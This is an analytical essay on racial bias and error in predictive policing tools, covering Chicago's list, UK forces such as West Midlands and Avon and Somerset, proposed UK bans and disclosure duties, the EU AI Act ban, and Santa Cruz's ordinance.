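Some errors in police records can be corrected. Los Angeles police misclassified about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012, and the mistake came to light in 2015. If the original reports survive, someone can reread them and correct the category. A department can also delete records of arrests that a court has ruled unlawful.

Removing every arrest that did not lead to a conviction would go further, but would leave much of the bias in place. Suppose equal numbers of men carry illegal guns in two neighbourhoods, and police arrest 60 of them in the first and 20 in the second. If half of the arrests in each place lead to convictions, the remaining records contain 30 arrests from the first and 10 from the second, which is still three to one. The comparison would be wrong even if every conviction were correct. Some are not, as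 the false reports in Chicago show, and people like McDaniel may accept a charge because fighting it costs too much.

Another option is to drop the types of record that depend most on officers' choices, as Chicago did with drug arrests in the sixth version of its list. Richardson and colleagues object that officers use discretion over nearly every kind of record, including when they decide whether to treat a call from the public as a crime. This is true, but police have far less choice about whether to record a gunshot wound than about whether to search someone for marijuana, so a score based mainly on shootings would carry less of this bias.

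Brantingham, PredPol's co-founder, has argued that researchers should work on detecting and correcting bias in police data instead of rejecting the data altogether. Correction requires outside evidence of what happened, so it can remove false records but cannot supply missing ones. Wrongly classified assaults can be checked against a written report, but there is no such evidence for the 40 men in the second neighbourhood whom police would have caught if they had searched as hard there as in the first.

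Richardson and colleagues therefore favour restricting or banning the use of data from periods of unlawful policing. None of the reform agreements they examined did this, even those that required better record-keeping in future. A ban would be simple to apply, but it would discard accurate records of shootings, and newer data would be no better if the misconduct continued. In Maricopa County, annual reviews found that biased stops and arrests went on for years after the court's ruling.

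### A list for services or for surveillance

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood note that wrongly including someone on the list is a small problem if the response is cheap and harmless, but a huge one if it is invasive. Even if the developers' 29% figure is right, 71 of every 100 people at the top of the list were not involved in gun violence in the next 18 months. Offering those 71 people job counselling would waste some money, but watching them and seeking the highest possible charges against them would be unjust.

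If a list were used only to offer help, extra arrests from over-policing in Black neighbourhoods would bring residents more offers, which they could refuse, rather than more surveillance. The objection that the list burdens people because of past police bias would largely disappear.

Chicago's list never worked this way, because officers delivered the offer and the threat in the same visit. Several senior officers believed that the scores were only for choosing whom to visit, but written orders also allowed their use in gang enforcement and prosecution. The county sheriff used them for a voluntary programme that taught conflict resolution and anger management to people in custody, which shows that the scores could support a service. But the police can always search a list they hold for suspects, and McDaniel's neighbours distrusted him merely because officers had come to his house. A health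 or social agency that kept the names from the police would avoid most of these problems.

A list meant for offering services does most harm to the people it leaves out, and Chicago's Strategic Subject List left out anyone without an arrest. The Chicago Office of Inspector General observed that a person arrested for a minor, non-violent offence could have a score while someone with a gunshot wound had none. The Chicago Police Department explained that it gave identification numbers to people it arrested, but not to victims.

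## Crime prediction in British police forces and legal bans

Chicago's police stopped scoring individuals in 2019, but some British forces still do, and many more forecast crime by area. No British law specifically bans either practice. In this section, bias means that police attention falls more heavily on one ethnic group than on another. Evidence about a tool's errors is treated separately, because a tool can be inaccurate without being biased.

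Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism*, published in February 2025, gives the fullest count of UK police forces that have used prediction tools. Amnesty's researchers sent freedom of information requests to police, searched public sources, and interviewed academics, community organisers and people in affected areas. They found at least 33 such forces, almost three-quarters of those in the UK. Of these, 32 had used place-based tools and 11 had used person-based ones, so ten had used both. The count includes forces that have since dropped their tools, and it does not distinguish between briefly trying a map and scoring thousands of people.

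Amnesty wants a complete ban on predictive policing. Its central argument, quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK police forces ‘supercharging racism’ with predictive policing*, is that stop-and-search and intelligence records contain bias, so forecasts based on them are "highly likely" to repeat it. Amnesty infers this from the data that goes into the tools. Bias in the forecasts themselves is harder to measure, as Amnesty's own examples show.

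### A knife-crime map in the West Midlands

West Midlands Police built their knife-crime model in-house. The model divides the area into one-kilometre squares and sorts them by the likelihood that a knife crime will injure young people there in the next four weeks. A team working on youth violence uses the results to decide where to patrol. The force also forecasts vehicle thefts by area, and estimates which stalkers will go on to commit serious crimes and which stalking victims will suffer them.

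According to Amnesty International UK, the system was wrong eight times out of ten. Whether that is better than guessing depends on how common these crimes are. A forecast that is right 20% of the time is ten times better than guessing if one square in 50 has such a stabbing in a typical four weeks, but no better if one in five does. The system's success rate also can't be compared with the 0.6% for PredPol's robbery and assault predictions in Plainfield. A West Midlands square is about 43 times the size of one of PredPol's, and each forecast covers 56 times the period, which makes it far easier to be right.

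To test for bias, someone would have to compare the map's errors in different neighbourhoods, for example by checking whether it overestimated stabbings in areas with more Black residents. An overall error rate does not show this.

Amnesty instead points to stop-and-search figures. In 2024 West Midlands officers stopped and searched 10.3 of every 1,000 Black people and 2.3 of every 1,000 white people, a ratio of about 4.5. The national figures Amnesty gives for the year to March 2023 are 24.5 and 5.9, a ratio of about 4.2. The West Midlands disparity is therefore large but close to the national one, so these figures don't show that the map increased it. The comparison can't rule that out, though, because most forces in the national average had also used prediction tools.

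The London example has the same weakness. From September 2020, police used a method that predicts crime from features of an area to direct patrols in the north of Lambeth and Southwark. Over most of the following year, officers in Lambeth searched Black people at more than four times the rate of white people, and 80% of the searches led to no further action. Without figures from before September 2020 or from similar areas that the method did not flag, it is impossible to tell how much the forecasts contributed.

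How much bias the West Midlands map takes from police records depends on which data its developers used. Records of stabbings, like the records of shootings in Chicago's scores, would carry less bias than records of knives found in searches. Even a perfectly accurate map could lead to unfair treatment if officers in a flagged square mostly searched young Black men.

The National Police Chiefs' Council told Computer Weekly that the public would expect forces to concentrate on areas with the most reported crime, and called hot-spot patrols "the bedrock of community policing". It acknowledged that stop and search can be harmful, particularly to Black people, and pointed to a national plan that requires forces to explain or reform racial disparities. The Home Office did not reply on the record. The council's argument is reasonable for maps of reported crime, within the limits that the Bogotá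 simulation showed, but it doesn't apply to scoring individuals, which 11 forces had done.

### Scoring people in Avon and Somerset

The best-documented person-based tools belong to Avon and Somerset Police, whose area includes Bristol. *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted* (Wilding and Burgess, 2026), an investigation for WIRED and Liberty Investigates, draws on hundreds of pages of documents obtained through public records requests. Liberty, the civil liberties group that runs Liberty Investigates, has a stake in the subject because it is supporting a Bristol man's legal case against the force, but the most important figures come from the police themselves.

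The force created at least 23 models, including ones for burglary, domestic abuse and missing people. Its Offender Management App, designed to hold data on about 300,000 people, scores how likely someone is to offend. According to police data from July 2025, the model identifies only one in three of the people who go on to offend, and one in four of the people it flags do not go on to offend.

If 900 people in the app go on to offend, the model flags 300 of them and misses 600. It also flags 100 people who don't offend. As with Chicago's list, whether this is good enough depends on whether police use the 400 names to offer help or to single out suspects.

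The figures may also flatter the model, because police are more likely to learn of offences by people they are already watching.

Other models did much worse. Eticas, an auditing firm, examined more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 models and found that most had low precision, meaning that a high proportion of the people they flagged were wrongly identified as risks. For more than three years, under 10% of the people flagged by the burglary model were correctly identified. The force replied that it had never used this model and that an automatic process had kept generating the scores. It says that it updates or turns off models with problems and that it is now looking for an independent reviewer.

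The force's evidence on race was a screenshot comparing the average risk scores of white people and people of colour, with the result "no significant difference". Equal averages can hide a large disparity. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people. Everyone in the first group scores 20, while in the second group 80 people score 0 and 20 score 100. Both groups average 20, but if police act on scores above 50, they will act only against people in the second group. Combining all people of colour into one group can also hide a disparity that affects only Black people.

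A more basic problem is that the comparison covers only people who already have scores. If police record a larger share of Bristol's Black residents as suspects, more of those residents will enter the app, whatever scores they then get. In Chicago, most of the racial disparity came from who was in the records. Eticas called the lack of further tests by ethnicity, gender and social class "a significant omission". The force has not shown that the app is free of bias, although these gaps do not prove that it is biased.

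### The models that Bristol stopped using

Two other models scored children on their risk of sexual or criminal exploitation. They used the Think Family Database, which the police and Bristol City Council launched in 2016 and which holds records on nearly half a million people. A charity supplied anonymised data on 1,000 children who had been sexually abused, and the sexual exploitation model searched for children with similar characteristics. Its scores rose if a child had mental health problems or was often absent from school. The criminal exploitation model also used data on free school meals and rent arrears.

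In 2018 researchers at Cardiff University warned that such variables could be proxies for poverty, so removing them might seem fairer. The police later stopped using the council's data for a different reason. They wanted one model for all five council areas in the region and could not get similar data from the other councils. The new version used only police records.

According to an independent review, this made the scores noticeably worse. One member of staff complained that recent victims of sexual offences scored lower than burglars. Others said that girls they knew to be at risk did not appear in the results. The original models were also limited, since most of the highest-scoring children already had social workers. But when a model loses data about people's circumstances and has only police records left, it can barely detect the risk to a child whom nobody has reported to the police.

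By June 2023 the council had stopped using both models, which staff had called "not fit for operational use". The reviewers could not test them because nobody could find the code or a list of the variables. The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* raises the possibility that the errors had already harmed people. The council says scores never replaced professional judgment, and the former head of the team that ran the database says his staff barely used them. There are too few records to check either claim.

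Cardoso (2026), in *Police use of AI*, an article for Liberty, cites Bristol as proof that voluntary openness has failed. In 2016 the force's ethics committee said the public must be told how and why police were making predictions, but for years few residents knew about the database. The force later set up an ethics group to review its models, but the group never met because the force had not identified a model with potential ethical issues, even though finding such issues was presumably the group's job.

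Liberty's current demands are narrower than Amnesty's. Liberty's *Predictive policing* calls for independent testing before any use, a named person responsible for each decision, a right to challenge it, and a ban on systems that prove unsafe or discriminatory. Amnesty would ban all of these tools regardless of test results.

### The government's plans

The government is expanding police use of AI. The Home Office factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (June 2026) sets out the department's support for forces and the role of a new National Centre for AI in Policing, known as PoliceAI. The College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales, is examining around 100 tools already in use, some of them for prediction. Its chief executive, Andy Marsh, wants to test them rigorously and spread the ones that work. Marsh ran Avon and Somerset Police for much of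 the time it was building its models.

*Police.AI*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, notes that central coordination allows a successful tool to be introduced nationally. A national rollout could replace 43 forces' separate experiments with one properly tested system, but it would also spread any bias the tests missed. In August 2025, the government announced an initial £4 million towards an interactive map of where crime is likely to happen across England and Wales, which it hopes to have working by 2030.

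Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ban on predictive policing* reports that Statewatch, a civil liberties group, obtained documents about a Ministry of Justice project to predict who will commit murder. The ministry has since renamed the project "sharing data to improve risk assessment".

Prediction is only a small part of how police use AI. A study led by Northumbria University found 70 AI tools in criminal justice, 27 of them in use. The tools included software for handling calls and drafting witness statements. PoliceAI has promised a public register of such tools, with a first version due in autumn 2026, according to Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing*.

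### Two proposals in Parliament

Siân Berry, a Green MP, proposed adding a ban on predictive policing to the Crime and Policing Bill as new clause 30, which the House of Commons debated on 18 June 2025. Its text appears in Parallel Parliament's *[2nd Allocated Day]* (2025), a copy of the official record. The clause would have stopped forces in England and Wales from using automated decisions, profiling or AI to assess the risk that a person or group would offend. It would also have banned predicting crimes from people's characteristics, location or past criminal behaviour.

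Berry argued in her speech, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), that the tools would always rely on flawed data, and that they infringe privacy and the presumption of innocence. Only the first argument is about bias. The second would apply even if the data were sound, because a person who has done nothing wrong could still object to police suspicion.

The clause would clearly have banned Avon and Somerset's offender scores, even if an officer reviewed each one. It's less clear whether it covered the West Midlands knife-crime map. The force could have argued that the map predicts events in a map square and doesn't profile anyone. Berry could have answered that the clause mentions the "past criminal behaviour" of groups, and that a record of past stabbings is a record of such behaviour.

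Berry also proposed new clause 22, which would have let people contest automated decisions and obtain a human review. But it covered only significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". If a program flags someone and an officer then decides to visit them, the decision is arguably the officer's. Most of the tools described here work like this, so the clause might have changed little about how police use them.

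In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Doocey proposed a duty to disclose instead of a ban. Amendment 431 would have required forces to publish details of every algorithmic tool that might affect people's rights, including predictive maps. Forces would have used the government's existing Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form for recording how a tool works, what data it uses and how people oversee it. Under national guidance, forces should already complete this form, but the law doesn't require them to.

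Lord Katz replied for the government that the form was designed for government departments, that its technical detail would confuse the public, and that disclosing every tool could reveal police tactics (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*). He added that equality law already requires forces to assess the risk of discrimination, and that the government was developing other ways to make police AI more transparent.

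The point about tactics has some merit, since a burglar could use tomorrow's patrol map. But a police force can disclose that it has a map, what data the map uses and how often it is wrong without publishing the map itself. The complaint about technical detail is weaker, because a plain summary could accompany the form, and researchers need the detail even if most residents don't.

Neither the ban nor the disclosure duty appears to have become law. The Bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, and the government's list of measures in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* includes neither. The list could omit a minor clause, but later sources also suggest that neither was enacted. Statewatch's *England and Wales*, written after the Act passed, states that no specific legal basis governs police use of AI there, and Liberty was still calling for legislation in July. *New standards body needed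 to stop ‘AI wild west’ in policing*, from the law reform charity JUSTICE, proposes an independent body with the power to set standards in statutory codes, as the Forensic Science Regulator does for forensic science.

### The European Union's narrower ban

The European Union has banned some crime prediction, although its law does not bind British police. Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act prohibits using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the assessment is based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. The Act's introductory text gives nationality, debt and type of car as examples of characteristics that cannot be the sole basis for such an assessment.

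The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. For example, if police have a witness and a fingerprint connecting a man to a burglary, they may use software to help analyse that evidence, but not to pick him out as a likely burglar because of his age, address and unpaid bills.

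Avon and Somerset's app would be a harder case. A force could say that recorded offences are objective facts and that an officer makes the final decision. A critic could reply that a conviction from three years ago is a fact about the old crime and does not show whether the person was involved in a new one. Much depends on the word "solely", and developers have an incentive to add a little other information so that the word no longer applies.

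The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission published guidelines on it two days later. Place-based forecasts generally fall outside the ban under these guidelines because they assess areas, not people, but police may not turn an area's score into a score for someone who lives there. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the ban. Fair Trials, a campaign group, argued during negotiations on the law that the ban should also cover place-based forecasts because they lead to the same discrimination.

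Person-based tools that fall outside the ban may still count as "high-risk". If they do, their developers must check the training data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. The same duties apply to developers of tools that predict who will become a victim, which the ban doesn't cover. Police tools must also be registered in a section of an EU database that the public can't see. The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for tools of this kind. The Act as passed also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

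### Santa Cruz and the Border Patrol

In June 2020 Santa Cruz, California, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. The city had been one of PredPol's earliest customers, so its ban, unlike the EU's, covered place-based software. The ban had little immediate effect on patrols because the police chief had already suspended the software in 2017. PredPol's successor company has since closed, so the ordinance now restricts what the city might buy instead.

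A city can restrict only its own departments. In November 2025 the Associated Press reported that the US Border Patrol was using licence-plate cameras, many of them far from the border, to monitor drivers across the country. An algorithm flagged vehicles as suspicious based on where they came from, where they were going and which route they took. Local police then stopped some of the drivers, giving reasons such as speeding or tinted windows.

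This is a form of person-based prediction, and a route can be a proxy for ethnicity. Someone who regularly drives between a border town and relatives further north is more likely than the average American to be Latino. But the investigation described individual cases and did not measure stops by race, so the size of any disparity is unknown. Ordinary traffic-stop data would not reveal it either, because a stop prompted by the algorithm but recorded as speeding looks the same as any other speeding stop. Measuring it would require knowing the race of every flagged driver who was stopped and comparing them with other drivers on the same roads.

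### What bans, audits and disclosure can reach

The legal proposals would affect the two main British examples very differently:

| Measure | West Midlands knife-crime map | Avon and Somerset offender scores |
|---|---|---|
| New clause 30 (proposed) | Unclear | Banned |
| EU ban, if it applied in Britain | Allowed | Unclear |
| Amendment 431 (proposed) | Disclosed | Disclosed |

The advantage of a ban is that nobody has to prove a tool is biased first, which is difficult when police hold all the data. But a ban also stops predictions that might protect people. New clause 30 would have prevented the West Midlands force from estimating which stalkers were likely to commit serious violence. Officers would still have had to decide which cases were most urgent, using their own judgment and much the same records. It is unclear whether that would be fairer, and a ban would make this harder to study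 because officers' judgments don't produce scores that can be checked.

An audit can identify a bad model without taking good ones out of use. Eticas could tell from performance data alone that most of the models it examined often flagged the wrong people. But audits need material that forces have not always kept, as the missing code in Bristol shows. Testing a model against police records also can't detect bias in the records themselves. An auditor would need outside evidence for that, such as surveys of victims or hospital records of knife wounds. The auditor also needs the power to stop a force from using a tool that fails, which is why Liberty wants PoliceAI to become a regulator.

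Disclosure is cheaper and covers every kind of tool, but it doesn't change any decisions on its own. It mainly helps outsiders find the tools that need an audit. A public register also wouldn't tell people whether they have a score. John Pegram, whose case Liberty supports, asked Avon and Somerset Police in early 2024 how they were using his data. They refused to say at first, and confirmed that he was in the Offender Management App only after he had hired solicitors. The following year they told him that he had no risk score because nothing had linked him to an offence in the previous two years. He still doesn't know what else the app holds about him, or whether it affects how officers treat him.
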